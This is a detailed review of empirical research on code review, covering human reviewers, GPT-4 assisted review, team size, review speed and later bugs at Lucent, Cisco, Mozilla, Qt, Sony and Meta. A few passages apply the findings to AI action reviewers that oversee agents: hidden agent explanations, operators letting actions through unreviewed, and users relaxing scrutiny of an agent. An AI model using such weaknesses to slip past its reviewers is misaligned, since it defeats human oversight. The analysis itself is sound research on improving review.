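GPT-4's reviews contained 42% of the planted issues on average, yet people who started from those reviews ended up with no more issues than people who worked alone. If a person and GPT-4 had missed issues independently, both would have missed the same issue about 0.50 × 0.58 = 29% of the time, so together they would have found about 71%. This estimate is rough because the person's figure is a median and GPT-4's is an average, and because both may have found the same easy issues.

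The comments suggest that people also searched less widely. Participants kept 89% of the points in the GPT-4 reviews and mostly commented on the same places in the code. People who started without a review varied more in where they looked. In one program, three people without a review raised eight issues in places that only one of them mentioned, compared with three such issues among three people who began with GPT-4's review.

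The GPT-4 reviews made the final reviews longer, but mainly by adding minor points. Two developers from outside the experiment rated the severity of the issues from 1 to 3. They gave the planted issues an average of 2.2 and the additional ones from GPT-4 an average of 1.6. One planted fault that GPT-4 missed made a program convert numbers to base 8 instead of base 16.

Neither kind of supplied review saved time, apparently because people had to read each comment and check it against the code. The differences in time and confidence could be due to chance, and with 24 reviews per condition, the experiment could also have missed moderate effects on the catch rate. Tufano and colleagues recommend showing people the automated review only after they have finished their own. This takes longer, but the person's search then doesn't depend on what the machine flagged.

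The 42% figure is for a 2023 model, and newer models are much stronger reviewers. People's responses to machine reviews may change more slowly. A modern tool's reviews might resemble the complete review in the experiment, which people accepted almost without exception. They were right to accept it, because it included all the planted issues and every point was correct. But this also means the experiment can't show whether people who rely on a very good reviewer would notice the few serious faults it misses.

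## Randomised trials of adding more human reviewers

If each reviewer catches half the faults in a piece of code, and reviewers miss faults independently, two should catch 75% and four about 94%. Real teams may gain less, because colleagues can share blind spots or talk each other out of a real fault. *An Experiment to Assess the Cost-Benefits of Code Inspections* (Porter, Siy and colleagues, 1997) reports a randomised trial of team size, run while a group at Lucent was building a commercial product.

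### Eighteen months of inspections at Lucent

The group was writing a compiler, a program that translates code into a form a computer can run, for the developers of Lucent's telephone switches. Between June 1994 and December 1995 it inspected each new piece of code, about 300 lines on average. One of the researchers joined the group and randomly assigned the format and reviewers for each inspection. The reviewers came from a pool of 11 experienced developers, six of them from the compiler project. All 11 had worked for the organisation for at least five years.

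The researchers randomly assigned each inspection one or two teams, with one, two or four reviewers per team besides the author. They ruled out two teams of four as too expensive. When there were two teams, they also randomised whether the author had to repair the faults the first team found before the second team started. Reviewers read the code alone, without checklists or assigned roles, and then met the author to agree on a list of faults. Lucent usually used one team of four.

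| Inspections in each format | One team | Two teams, no repair between | Two teams, repair between |
|---|---|---|---|
| One reviewer per team | 7 | 18 | 5 |
| Two reviewers per team | 26 | 15 | 4 |
| Four reviewers per team | 13 | – | – |

These 88 inspections involved 130 meetings. For each inspection, the researchers measured the faults found per thousand lines, the hours people spent, and the working days between the inspection request and the meeting. They counted only faults in how the program worked, which made up 18% of the issues that teams recorded. Another 60% concerned readability or coding style, and 22% needed no change.

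### Two reviewers found as much as four

Porter and colleagues conclude that the format of an inspection did not significantly influence how many faults people found. Teams of four found no more faults than teams of two. Splitting four reviewers into two pairs, or a pair into two single reviewers, made no difference. Repairing the code between teams also made no difference once the researchers compared inspections from the same period.

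The one exception, which the paper's abstract leaves out, was that single reviewers found fewer faults than teams of two or four. The researchers dropped that format in early 1995 to protect the product. Only seven inspections support this result, but they took place early, which makes it more convincing. Inspections found a median of 18 faults per thousand lines in the first summer and 10 afterwards, so the timing should have favoured the single reviewers. However, one of the two people who turned out to affect the results most never happened to review alone.

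Adding reviewers increased the hours of work but usually not the wait. The median wait was about 10 working days in every format except the one where two pairs of reviewers inspected the code in turn, with repairs in between. That format took 20 days, though this figure comes from only four inspections. In *What Makes Inspections Work?*, Porter and Votta attribute the delay to the time needed to schedule the second inspection, a problem that an AI reviewer running on demand wouldn't have.

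Four reviewers did no better than two, which is puzzling. Reading alone, each person in a team of four found as many faults as each person in a team of two, and teammates rarely found the same ones, so the larger teams should have brought roughly twice as many faults to their meetings. Porter and colleagues point out that teams of four dismissed more of the issues their members raised, possibly including real faults.

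Chance is another possible explanation. At the overall median of 12 faults per thousand lines, a typical 300-line piece yielded only three or four, some of which people first noticed at the meeting. With so few, reviewers could easily have found none of the same faults, and 13 inspections by teams of four might not have been enough to show a real gain.

The researchers simulated the trial beforehand and calculated that five inspections per format could reveal a difference of 7.5 percentage points in the catch rate. But their simulated code averaged 53 to 107 faults per thousand lines. The real code had fewer, unless Lucent's reviewers missed more than three quarters of the faults, and having fewer faults makes differences harder to detect. The trial is therefore decent evidence against a very large benefit from the third and fourth reviewers, but it can't rule out a moderate one.

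The result also comes from one project in one company, and few of the reviewers had much experience with C++, the project's programming language. All the reviewers had the same general task, so the trial didn't test teams in which each member looks for a different type of fault. That arrangement worked best in the experiments on requirements documents.

### The code and the reviewers mattered more than the format

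The number of faults found varied widely even among inspections with the same format. To explain this, *Understanding the Sources of Variation in Software Inspections* (Porter, Siy and colleagues, 1997) fitted a statistical model to the 88 inspections. The table shows how much of the variation the model attributed to each factor, as a sum of squares. These numbers are meaningful only in comparison with each other, and a larger one means that the factor explained more.

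| Factor | Variation explained (sum of squares) | Could it be chance? |
|---|---|---|
| Size of the code | 60 | Very unlikely (p < 0.001) |
| Which part of the compiler it belonged to | 44 | Unlikely (p = 0.03) |
| Whether reviewer F took part | 35 | Very unlikely (p < 0.001) |
| Whether reviewer B took part | 33 | Very unlikely (p < 0.001) |
| Repair between teams | 4 | Yes (p = 0.2) |
| Number of reviewers per team | 3 | Yes (p = 0.6) |
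| One team or two | 1 | Yes (p = 0.5) |
| Unexplained | 192 | |

In Porter and Votta's summary, the code and the reviewers explained 50% of the variation in the number of faults found, and the review format explained 3%. This is weaker evidence about reviewing than it may appear, because the model doesn't predict the share of faults that reviewers caught. Large pieces of code probably yielded more faults simply because they contained more. The effect of the part of the compiler is also hard to separate from the effect of the programmer, because one programmer wrote 17 of the 19 pieces that handled the symbol table, where reviewers found the fewest faults.

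The differences between individual reviewers are better evidence about skill. Two of the 11 reviewers made more difference than all the changes of format together. The model may overestimate their effect, because the researchers started with all 11 reviewers in it and kept only those whose inclusion best explained the data. But the same two also stood out when the researchers analysed private reading and meetings separately.

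The model may also understate the value of a larger team. If reviewers are picked at random from 11 people, a single reviewer has an 18% chance of being B or F, a pair has a 35% chance of including at least one of them, and a team of four has a 62% chance. If B and F were unusually good at finding faults, larger teams would benefit from having them more often, but that benefit would be counted in the model as an effect of B and F, not of team size. Adding people may therefore still help a manager who doesn't know who the best reviewers are and so can't simply choose them.

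### Meetings and second readings

Votta's evidence against Fagan's confidence in inspection meetings came from 20 design inspections at AT&T. Only about 5% of the faults on the final lists first came up at the meeting, according to McCarthy, Porter and colleagues in *An Experiment to Assess Cost-Benefits of Inspection Meetings and their Alternatives*.

The Lucent trial seemed to contradict this, because teams first noticed 30% of their faults at the meeting. Differences in how people prepared may partly explain the result. Some developers told McCarthy and colleagues that they searched for faults before the meeting, while others said they read mainly to get to know the code and left the search for later. Large numbers of new faults at meetings were associated with particular developers.

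A meeting gives everyone a second look at the code, so a fault first noticed there wasn't necessarily found through teamwork. McCarthy and colleagues went back to their notes on the trial and could trace how these faults were found in 40% of the inspections. In those inspections, only 30% of the faults first noticed at the meeting were found during or just after a visible group discussion. This is a rough measure, because a remark early in a meeting can help someone spot a fault much later.

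A controlled experiment then compared a meeting with a second reading alone. Porter and Votta describe how 21 graduate students and 27 professional developers inspected documents in one of three ways:

- Some read alone to become familiar with the document, then met to look for faults.
- Others looked for faults alone, then met to combine their lists and look for more.
- The rest looked for faults alone twice and never met.

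The people who never met found the most faults. They did no better than the second group in the first reading, but they found more new faults in their second reading than the second group did at its meeting. Meetings helped by removing false alarms. Reviewers in the Lucent trial dropped about 26% of their issues at the meeting, though nobody knows how many of those were real faults.

Lucent later built a web tool that let reviewers in different places work without meeting. *Reducing inspection interval in large-scale software development* estimates that the tool shortened inspections by 20 to 25%. Porter and Votta report no apparent loss in faults found, but they had only early results.

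### Estimating how many faults remain

When two people review the same code separately, the overlap between the faults they find gives a rough estimate of how many they both missed. The method, called capture-recapture, comes from biology. Researchers catch some animals, mark and release them, then count how many of the next catch are marked. If most are, the population is probably small. *Capture-recapture in software inspections after 10 years research* (2004) dates the method's use in software inspections to 1992.

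Suppose the first reviewer finds 20 faults, the second finds 15, and 10 are on both lists. The second reviewer found 10 of the first reviewer's 20, which suggests a catch rate of 50%. If the second reviewer also caught 50% of all the faults, then 15 is half of the total, and the total is 30. In general, if the reviewers find n₁ and n₂ faults, with m in common, then

estimated total = n₁ × n₂ / m = 20 × 15 / 10 = 30.

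Together they found 20 + 15 − 10 = 25 different faults, so about 5 remain.

The calculation assumes that the second reviewer is no more likely to find a fault the first reviewer found than one the first reviewer missed. This assumption fails when the reviewers share blind spots. Suppose the code also contains 30 faults that neither reviewer knows how to recognise, such as uses of MD5 that both believe are safe. Their lists stay the same, so the estimate is still 30, but the true total is 60 and 35 faults remain undetected.

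To see the error in general, suppose there are N faults. The reviewers catch shares c₁ and c₂ of them, and both catch a share q. Then

estimated total = N × c₁c₂ / q.

If the reviewers miss faults independently, q equals c₁c₂ and the estimate is right on average. If they tend to catch and miss the same faults, q is larger and the estimate is too low. This may also happen with two AI reviewers that have similar training.

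This can happen even if reviewers' weaknesses aren't identical, because some faults are harder for everyone. Suppose two reviewers each have a 90% chance of catching each of 20 easy faults and a 10% chance of catching each of 20 hard ones. On average, each reviewer finds 20 faults, and about 16.4 are on both lists. The formula gives a total of about 24, which would mean the reviewers had found almost all the faults, but they have missed about 16 of the 40.

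The estimate can also be too high when reviewers look for different types of fault, because they will find few of the same faults even if together they find nearly all of them. If they find none of the same faults, the formula divides by zero. Porter and colleagues tried the method in the Lucent trial and gave it up, partly because reviewers often had completely different lists.

Tests on documents with known faults confirm that low estimates are the usual problem. *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Capture-Recapture Models for Estimating Software Defect Content* (Briand, El-Emam and colleagues, 2001) compared several versions of the method, including some that allow for faults being easier or harder to find, on requirements documents with 15 to 29 known faults. Six to eight professionals at NASA had read each document separately. No version was accurate enough with fewer than four reviewers,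 and the estimates could be far too low.

A rough estimate may be good enough for deciding whether to review something again. *Evaluating Capture-Recapture Models with Two Inspectors* (El-Emam and Laitenberger, 1999) gives the example of a team that finds 20 of 30 faults when the capture-recapture estimate of the total is 24. The team appears to have caught 83% of the faults but has caught 67%. If the company's standard is 57%, the average in a review of earlier research, the team passes either way. If the standard were 75%, the low estimate would wrongly let the document through. In the paper's simulations, a version of the formula adapted to small numbers led to better decisions than never reviewing anything twice.

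## Company records on review size, speed and time pressure

Many programming teams follow three rules for code review. Reviewers should look at no more than 200 to 400 lines at a time, read no faster than 300 to 500 lines an hour, and stop after 60 to 90 minutes. The numbers come from a 2006 study by SmartBear, a company that sells code review software. The study covered 2,500 reviews by a team at Cisco, far more than any experiment on change size. But the programmers chose how much to review and how fast, and nobody counted the faults they missed. Some lesser-known records give a better idea of how much hurrying harms reviews.

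### What SmartBear counted at Cisco

In an article for CM Crossroads, SmartBear describes how 50 developers of MeetingPlace, Cisco's conferencing system, reviewed every change for ten months using SmartBear's tool, Code Collaborator. The tool recorded how many lines each review covered and how long people spent on it. The reviews covered 3.2 million lines, an average of 1,280 per review, so either many reviews were far above the later limits or a few were enormous.

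Reviewers could log defects in the tool, but SmartBear did not fully trust those logs, according to Conley's blog post *Smart Bear, Cisco, and the Largest Study on Code Review Ever*, so it picked 300 reviews at random and read the discussions. It counted any code change that would not have happened without the review as a defect, which includes much besides bugs. SmartBear's founder, Jason Cohen, told Dr. Dobb's that reviewers commonly find a problem in a code comment or ask for a better one. No defects were found in 61% of the sampled reviews, which leaves about 117 reviews with at least one. The average was 32 defects per thousand lines.

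SmartBear plotted this last measure, defect density, against the size of the change and the reviewer's speed. Changes under 200 lines often had several times the average density. When reviewers read faster than 450 lines an hour, density was below average in 87% of cases. SmartBear treats density as a measure of how well the reviewer worked, and concluded that people review badly when they take on too much or go too fast.

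The time limit has a weaker basis. In the CM Crossroads article, SmartBear derives it from the other two limits, because reading 400 lines at 400 lines an hour takes one hour. But a careful person who reads 200 lines an hour needs two hours for the same change, so the advice to slow down conflicts with the time limit. The limit may still be sensible, since Conley reports that the full study also describes a sharp drop in effectiveness after about an hour. Fagan had already limited inspection sessions to two hours.

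### Dividing the same hour by more lines

The density of faults found can fall steeply even if a reviewer works equally well on every change. Suppose a reviewer finds 15 faults an hour and the code contains 100 faults per thousand lines.

| Lines in the change | Time spent | Faults present | Faults found | Found per thousand lines | Catch rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 1 hour | 20 | 15 | 75 | 75% |
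| 1,000 | 1 hour | 100 | 15 | 15 | 15% |
| 1,000 | 5 hours | 100 | 75 | 75 | 75% |

The catch rate is lower in the second row than in the first only because the reviewer stopped after an hour. On SmartBear's chart, the two rows would make it look as if the reviewer cannot cope with large changes. Splitting the 1,000 lines into five changes would help only if the team spent an hour on each. If it still spent one hour in total, the reviewer would find 3 faults in each change, or 15 altogether.

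The example is close to what SmartBear saw. SmartBear advises expecting about 15 defects an hour, and Conley quotes the full study as saying that reviewers found fewer than 20 an hour in 94% of reviews, regardless of size. Only some small changes had much higher rates.

The chart of density against speed has the same problem, because

defects per thousand lines = 1,000 × (defects per hour) ÷ (lines per hour).

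If reviewers find defects at a steady rate, defect density must fall as they read faster. At 15 defects an hour, a reviewer covering about 470 lines an hour would match the study's average density of 32 defects per thousand lines, and any faster reviewer would fall below it. SmartBear saw density drop below average at 400 to 450 lines an hour and concluded that reviewing starts to suffer at that speed, but a steady rate of finding defects would produce a drop at nearly the same speed. The close match is partly luck, since both averages are rough and most reviews found nothing.

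In *Evaluating a Causal Model of Review Factors in an Industrial Setting*, Laitenberger, Leszak and colleagues (1999) had already urged caution about an earlier inspection study that used size on both sides of its equation. Using size this way also exaggerates results for tiny changes. One defect in a 20-line change gives a density of 50 per thousand lines, the same as 50 defects in a 1,000-line change.

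Large changes may also have contained fewer defects per line before review, for example because some of them brought in finished code from elsewhere. Cohen himself told Dr. Dobb's that a high defect density points to risky code, which differs from reading it as a sign of good reviewing.

SmartBear interpreted a low defect density as bad reviewing when the change was large, but as good code when the author had explained the change. In about 15% of reviews, the author had added explanatory notes, and reviewers found very few defects. SmartBear considered whether the notes had made reviewers less careful, but after reading a sample of the discussions, it decided that writing the notes had led authors to fix their own mistakes first. Conley found the first explanation more plausible and wanted to know how often reviewers found defects in the lines with notes, which SmartBear did not report. Anthropic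 had a similar worry when it hid the agent's explanations from its action reviewer.

### The promise of 70 to 90%

SmartBear's *Best Practices for Code Review* still says that a review of 200 to 400 lines over 60 to 90 minutes should find 70 to 90% of the defects. The Cisco study can't support any such figure because it didn't count the defects that reviewers missed.

Experiments with planted faults give lower detection rates. People reviewed the small jEdit change well within all three limits and caught 59% of the faults, though unfamiliar code probably made the task harder than usual. In the same experiment, participants reviewed one of the large changes at about 1,200 lines an hour and still caught 35% of its faults, which contradicts SmartBear's remark that anyone reading more than 1,000 lines an hour probably isn't looking at the code.

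On the same page, SmartBear advertises that light reviews with a tool take less than 20% of the time of formal inspections and find just as many bugs. Cisco did not run formal inspections of the same code, as Conley points out, so SmartBear had to compare its results with published figures from other companies.

Others have repeated the limits and made them sound firmer. The software company Atlassian attributes them to Cisco and adds that reviewers find most defects in the first 200 lines. SmartBear plotted only one defect density for each whole change, which doesn't show where in the change reviewers found the defects.

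### Records that reveal some of the misses

A better test of review speed needs records of what reviewers missed. Kemerer and Paulk (2009), in *The Impact of Design and Code Reviews on Software Quality*, used records from a training course called the Personal Software Process. Programmers on the course typically write ten programs and record their faults at each stage. From the seventh program on, they review their own design and code before compiling. Compiling and testing then expose faults that the programmers missed in review, so the researchers could calculate the share of all recorded faults that were found in review.

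One study covered two sets of programs, of 371 and 246, and adjusted for differences in the programmers' ability and in other parts of their work. Slower reviews caught a larger share of faults. At 200 lines an hour or less, programmers caught nearly two thirds of the faults in their designs and more than half of those in their code.

*An Empirical Study of Process Discipline and Software Quality* (Paulk, 2005), an earlier dissertation on data from the same course, gives more detail. Paulk judged ability by the quality of each person's first three programs, written before the course introduced reviews. The table also includes 162 code inspections from a company that maintained a highly reliable system, where the recommended limit was 250 lines an hour.

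| Average catch rate | Faster than the limit | Within the limit | Could the difference be chance? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Own code, programs in C | 42% | 52% | Very unlikely (p < 0.001) |
| Own code, programs in C++ | 44% | 53% | Unlikely (p = 0.006) |
| Own designs, programs in C | 48% | 67% | Very unlikely (p < 0.001) |
| Own designs, programs in C++ | 50% | 57% | Yes (p = 0.14) |
| Company inspections of code | 72% | 61% | Yes (p = 0.10) |

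For code on the course, each extra hour of review per thousand lines was associated with a catch rate 2 to 4 percentage points higher. Slowing from 400 to 200 lines an hour adds 2.5 hours per thousand lines, so it would raise the catch rate by roughly 5 to 10 percentage points. That is a modest gain for doubling the review time, though it may be worthwhile where a missed fault is expensive. Paulk found no speed at which the catch rate suddenly dropped, and suggested that people find their own best rate or weigh the extra time against the cost of later repairs.

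After Paulk controlled for review speed, program size made no clear difference to the share of faults people caught in their code. This result is more informative than SmartBear's chart because the catch rate isn't calculated from program size. But the programs were all course exercises, so the result is weak evidence about very large changes.

The estimates have other weaknesses. People were reviewing their own work, so they already understood it but may have repeated the misunderstanding that caused a fault. They also chose their own speed. Careful people may both review more slowly and be better at finding faults, and the adjustment for ability may not fully remove this difference. Finding many faults can also slow a reviewer down, because the reviewer has to stop and record them. Speed, size, ability and coding time together explained only about 8 to 10% of the variation in catch rates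 for code, and many reviews caught either none of the faults or all of them.

The course results may not apply everywhere. At the company, faster inspections caught a larger share of faults, though the difference could be due to chance. Paulk suspects that the company had so many other quality checks that a weakness in one made little difference. Experienced inspectors may also read simple code quickly and slow down for harder code, so a high speed would be a sign of easy code rather than carelessness.

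### Preparation time and size at Lucent

Laitenberger and colleagues tried to separate the effects of preparation time and code size in ordinary company reviews. They had records from a Lucent centre in Nuremberg that made optical networking equipment, including 101 code reviews with a median of 1,450 lines, well above SmartBear's limits. Their statistical model jointly estimated how strongly preparation time depended on code size and how strongly the number of defects found depended on each of them.

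| Link in the code reviews | Strength (1 would be a one-for-one link) | Could it be chance? |
|---|---|---|
| More code, more preparation time | 0.29 | Unlikely (p < 0.01) |
| More preparation time, more defects found | 0.56 | Unlikely (p < 0.01) |
| More code, more defects found in the same preparation time | 0.13 | Yes |

The strengths are in standard deviations, on a logarithmic scale. Among code reviews of the same size, one standard deviation more preparation time tended to go with 0.56 standard deviations more defects found. Reviewers prepared only slightly longer for larger components, so they generally had less time for each line, as in the second row of the arithmetic example. Reviews of specifications and designs also found more defects when reviewers prepared longer.

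Preparation time is the total for all reviewers, so a high total may reflect more reviewers or more hours each. When the researchers used time per reviewer instead, it still predicted the number of defects found. Extra preparation time had diminishing returns, perhaps because reviewers tire or because the remaining defects are harder to find. As in the course data, some of the link between time and defects found may exist because finding defects takes time. The records include only the number of defects reviewers found, not the share of all defects they caught.

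Witter dos Santos and Nunes (2018), in *Investigating the effectiveness of peer code review in distributed software development*, analysed 8,329 reviews at a company that makes software for routers and switches. Larger changes took longer to get through review and drew fewer messages. A change can wait for days before a reviewer opens it, so the longer time doesn't mean that anyone read more carefully. Reviewers may have written fewer messages because they skimmed the larger changes, or because some of those changes were routine.

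### Busy reviewers at Mozilla

If time per line matters, reviewers with too much to do should miss more bugs. In *Investigating Code Review Quality* (2015), Kononenko, Baysal and colleagues looked for this effect at Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser. They examined 28,127 reviews of changes that Mozilla accepted in 2013. SZZ, the method that traces a bug fix back to earlier changes, indicated that 54% of these reviews had missed a bug. This figure is doubtful, partly because Mozilla's tracker also holds feature requests, which the researchers had to count as bugs.

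The researchers measured workload by the number of review requests waiting for the reviewer. Reviewers with longer queues more often approved changes that later caused bugs, both in the whole project and in each of the three largest parts the researchers examined separately. The analysis controlled for the size of the change, the number of files and the reviewer's experience, among other things. If they used natural logarithms, their estimates imply that a reviewer with ten requests waiting was about 4 percentage points more likely to approve a faulty change than one with none. The difference was about 9 points for the desktop browser and 11 for the Android version.

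This is a small effect next to that of size. On the same assumption, a change of 340 lines was about 23 points more likely to cause a bug than one of 34 lines, the median. But that number can't be read as a fall in the reviewer's catch rate, because larger changes give programmers more chances to make a mistake. Suppose each line has a 0.5% chance of containing a fault that the reviewer misses, regardless of the size of the change. The chance that at least one fault gets through is then

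1 − 0.995²⁰ ≈ 10% for 20 lines, and 1 − 0.995²⁰⁰ ≈ 63% for 200 lines.

The reviewer is equally good in both cases. SZZ adds to the problem because a change with more lines is more likely to contain one that a later fix removes. Records like Mozilla's are therefore good evidence that large changes are riskier, but they can't show how much of the risk comes from poorer reviewing.

This objection applies less to the result for queues, because the researchers controlled for size when comparing reviewers. Still, the busiest reviewers may be responsible for the most difficult code, and all the factors together explained only 13% of the variation across the project. A long queue is also only a rough sign of hurry, since a reviewer can let requests wait.

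Kononenko and colleagues also looked at the priority of each bug report, expecting people to rush urgent work. In one of their analyses of the Android browser, patches with the highest priority were 17 points more likely to cause a later bug. Across Mozilla as a whole, patches with the lowest priority were 13 points less likely to cause one in one analysis, but priority was dropped from the other. Neither analysis showed an effect for the desktop browser. Developers have called Mozilla's priority labels too vague to be useful, and patches for urgent bugs may cause more bugs because the code is fragile rather than because people rushed.

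None of these studies recorded deadlines. A direct test would give randomly chosen reviewers less time for the same change and count the planted faults they missed. Without such a test, the best estimate of how hurrying affects review comes from people who chose their own speed, and people who read quickly by choice may differ from people rushed by a deadline. For an AI reviewer, the nearest equivalent of hurrying is a low effort setting, which an operator can choose to save time or money and can test directly. A queue of waiting actions need not affect the model if the operator can run more copies of it.

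Volunteers on open-source projects often respond to pressure by not reviewing. The developers cited by Rigby and colleagues preferred to ignore a patch rather than rush through it and perhaps miss a serious flaw. The share of ignored patches ranged from 3% on one project to 66% on another. When a project requires approval before it accepts a change, an ignored patch stays out and does no harm to the code. An action reviewer has to give a verdict while the agent waits. If its operator lets actions through whenever the reviewer is too slow, the operator is in effect approving them unread.

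## Project records and surveys on who reviews, approval habits and what gets found

If people approve changes without reading them properly, the code they approve should have more bugs later. Researchers have tested this by comparing the parts of a program that received careful review with the parts that didn't. The first large study found the expected pattern, but two attempts to repeat the result mostly failed. Other project records and surveys cover whom to ask for a review and what reviewers comment on.

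### Lightly reviewed code and later bugs

*The Impact of Code Review Coverage and Code Review Participation* (McIntosh, Kamei and colleagues, 2014) examined two releases of Qt, a toolkit for building applications, and one release each of VTK and ITK, toolkits for graphics and image analysis. The researchers also tried Android and LibreOffice, but could match only 2% and 14% of those projects' changes, respectively, to a review. For each directory of code, they counted the bugs that developers fixed in the six months after the release.

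The study's statistical model accounted for other likely causes of bugs, including a component's size and complexity, its earlier bugs, how much of its code had changed, and how many people had worked on it. It also accounted for the number of occasional contributors, who had each made less than 5% of a component's changes and might not know the code well.

With these controls, components with a larger share of reviewed changes later had fewer bugs in Qt 5.0 and VTK, but the share made no clear difference in Qt 5.1 or ITK. The paper's counts can also be compared without controls.

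| Release | Fully reviewed components with later bugs | Other components with later bugs |
|---|---|---|
| Qt 5.0 | 222 of 1,201 (18%) | 32 of 138 (23%) |
| Qt 5.1 | 131 of 1,175 (11%) | 56 of 162 (35%) |
| VTK 5.10 | 1 of 8 (13%) | 14 of 162 (9%) |
| ITK 4.3 | 20 of 125 (16%) | 4 of 93 (4%) |

The largest gap in favour of review is in Qt 5.1, but the model showed no clear effect of review there. Other properties of those components, such as having many occasional contributors, may explain the gap. In ITK, fully reviewed components had bugs more often than the rest. The result depends a lot on the release and on what the researchers control for.

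McIntosh and colleagues then looked for signs of careless approval among the fully reviewed components. VTK had too few of these to include.

| Sign of careless approval | Qt 5.0 | Qt 5.1 | ITK 4.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody commented on the change | More later bugs | More later bugs | More later bugs |
| Only the author approved it | More later bugs | No clear link | No clear link |
| Approval came faster than 200 lines an hour | No clear link | More later bugs | No clear link |

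The paper's abstract says that low participation in review could mean up to five additional bugs in a component. That figure is the model's prediction for a Qt 5.0 component in which at least 84% of the changes were approved only by their own authors. The researchers rounded every positive prediction up to the next whole number, so 4.1 bugs would become five and 0.1 would become one. Their statement that a typical Qt 5.0 component should contain at least one bug once the reviewed share falls below 60% therefore means only that the prediction has risen above zero.

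Some of the worst components also had other problems. The nine that make up QtSerialPort had many bugs, and at most 10% of their changes had gone through review. But developers had started that code in an experimental area with lax rules, before Qt adopted its review tool, and experimental code may well have more bugs even if someone reviews it.

### Two attempts to repeat the result

In *A Study of the Quality-Impacting Practices of Modern Code Review*, Shimagaki, Kamei and colleagues (2016) tried the same approach on Sony Mobile phone software with about 1,000 authors. Neither the share of reviewed code nor the length of discussion, self-approval or hasty approval improved their predictions of which components would have bugs after release. They couldn't test the absence of discussion separately because their other measures already predicted it almost perfectly.

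Three new measures did help identify buggy components. Components had fewer bugs if Sony's own developers had written more of the code, rather than taking it from Android or a supplier, and if authors revised their changes more during review. They had more bugs if authors more often tested their own changes without anyone else checking. But the two measures of behaviour during review, revision and self-testing, added very little. On a scale where 0 is guessing and 1 is separating buggy from clean components perfectly, the model scored 0.614 with the traditional measures and 0.669 with the in-house share added. Adding the two review measures raised it only to 0.674, after a correction for overfitting.

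Interviews with 15 staff suggested why the older measures failed. Some teams discussed changes in person, in Japanese, so a review with no written comments could have involved a long conversation. Reviewers also handled urgent fixes first, so a slow approval might only mean the change had waited in a queue. All 25 senior engineers who answered a later questionnaire agreed that priorities could make review times meaningless.

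Krutauz, Dey and colleagues (2020), in *Do Code Review Measures Explain the Incidence of Post-Release Defects?*, repeated a later version of the analysis on the Qt data, which McIntosh gave them, and applied it to six releases of Google's Chrome browser. Their full model explained 62% of the variation in later bugs in Qt 5.0 and 66% in Qt 5.1. Without the review measures, it still explained 61% and 64%. The review measures that appeared to matter also differed between releases and depended on which overlapping measures the researchers dropped. McIntosh told them that review measures were never likely to outweigh traditional ones such as size and earlier bugs.

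Krutauz and colleagues then used a Bayesian network, a method that maps which measures are directly linked and which only through others. Across both projects together, no review measure had a direct link to later bugs. Two direct links did appear in single releases:

- In Qt 5.0, 6% of directories with no undiscussed changes had later bugs, compared with 42% of those with two or more.
- In Chrome 39, 18% of directories with fewer than 10 reviews had later bugs, compared with 70% of those with 36 or more.

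Busy directories in Chrome have more changes, so they have more reviews and more bugs. The link between reviews and bugs therefore doesn't show that reviewing code causes bugs. The Qt figures have the same weakness, because a busy directory is also more likely to have two undiscussed changes.

### Whether careless approval causes bugs

These results weaken the evidence that careless approval causes bugs, but they don't show that it is harmless. Careless approval can cause bugs and still add little to a model's predictions, especially when the model already includes its effects. Suppose reviewers carelessly approve changes to one component all year. Developers find some of the resulting bugs before the release, and users find others afterwards. In a model that controls for the earlier bugs, those bugs will help predict the later ones, and careless approval may add little even though it caused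 both.

The records can also mislead in the other direction. Krutauz and colleagues point out that teams probably assign more reviewers to code with a bad history, so careful review may go together with many bugs.

The larger problem is that neither these measures nor the email archives of open-source projects show how carefully anyone read the code. Even a reviewer who comments on a variable name may have only glanced at the code.

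The claim that having no review at all is harmful has somewhat more support. *Four Eyes Are Better Than Two* (Bavota and Russo, 2015) studied three large open-source systems and, according to Shimagaki and colleagues, found that unreviewed code was twice as likely to introduce bugs. But developers may skip review for particular kinds of change, so the difference may not be due to review alone. Experiments with planted faults, such as the one on file order, are better evidence that reviewers miss more when they pay less attention.

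### What an approval commits the reviewer to

Paid Google developers write most of Chrome. A reviewer on the project approves a change by replying "lgtm" ("looks good to me"). Krutauz and colleagues describe this as the end of a cycle in which the author keeps revising until the reviewers are satisfied. The reply means the reviewer has judged that the code can go in, but it doesn't record which files they read, what they tested or how sure they were.

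Qt's review tool, Gerrit, records more detail. A reviewer gives a positive or negative score of 1 or 2. The sign shows whether the reviewer agrees with the change, and the number shows how confident they are. People or programs that test the change give a separate score. A team can therefore tell whether a reviewer saw no problem or was confident enough to approve, and whether anyone has run the code.

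At Meta, a change needs only one acceptance to move on to further testing and release. *Improving Code Reviewer Recommendation* (Rigby, Rogers and colleagues, 2023) describes the company's procedure as similar in structure to those at Google and Microsoft. When one approval is enough, it matters a great deal who gives it and whether that person feels responsible.

Trust in the author also affects how closely people look. In a discussion with researchers, senior developers at Mozilla said they review volunteers' changes more rigorously than those of staff, because volunteers might leave before fixing the problems they cause, while staff can repair their own mistakes quickly. Changes by staff were somewhat more likely to break something, but staff also take on harder work under tighter deadlines. Users may similarly look less closely at an AI agent's requests after approving a long run of good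 ones.

### One named reviewer or a whole group

Authors at Meta can ask a whole team to review a change without naming anyone. Rigby and colleagues suspected a bystander effect, in which each member waits for someone else to act, and tested this in a randomised trial with 12,500 authors. For half of them, whenever they asked only a team, the software also named one person, picked at random from the three reviewers it ranked most suitable.

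In Meta's trial, naming a reviewer cut the time in review by 11.6%. Reviewers spent about as long looking at each change as before, so they don't seem to have sped up by skimming. Changes that already had a named reviewer didn't become slower, as one developer had feared they would. The trial is strong evidence that naming a reviewer speeds up review, but Meta did not measure whether named reviewers caught more faults.

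Kucera, Feitosa and colleagues (2026), in *Group versus Individual Review Requests*, did look at faults, using records of 66,318 changes to Mozilla's Firefox browser. About a third of the changes went only to a group, and most of the rest only to named people. Mozilla later linked 25.6% of the changes to a regression, a fault that breaks something that used to work.

Changes sent to a group had 30% lower odds of causing a regression, after controls for size, type of task, team and other factors. If a change sent to a named person had a 26% chance of causing a regression, the same change sent to a group would have about a 20% chance. Group requests took about as long as individual ones. Both kinds averaged 1.16 completed reviews, so extra reviewers can't explain the difference in regressions.

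Kucera and colleagues suggest that people who pick a change from a group's queue may be better suited to review it than the person its author would have chosen. This is plausible, because authors often turn to a group when they don't know whom to ask. But the requests were not assigned at random. Automatic rules send changes to certain files to a group, and the types of change that reach groups may be safer in ways the model did not account for.

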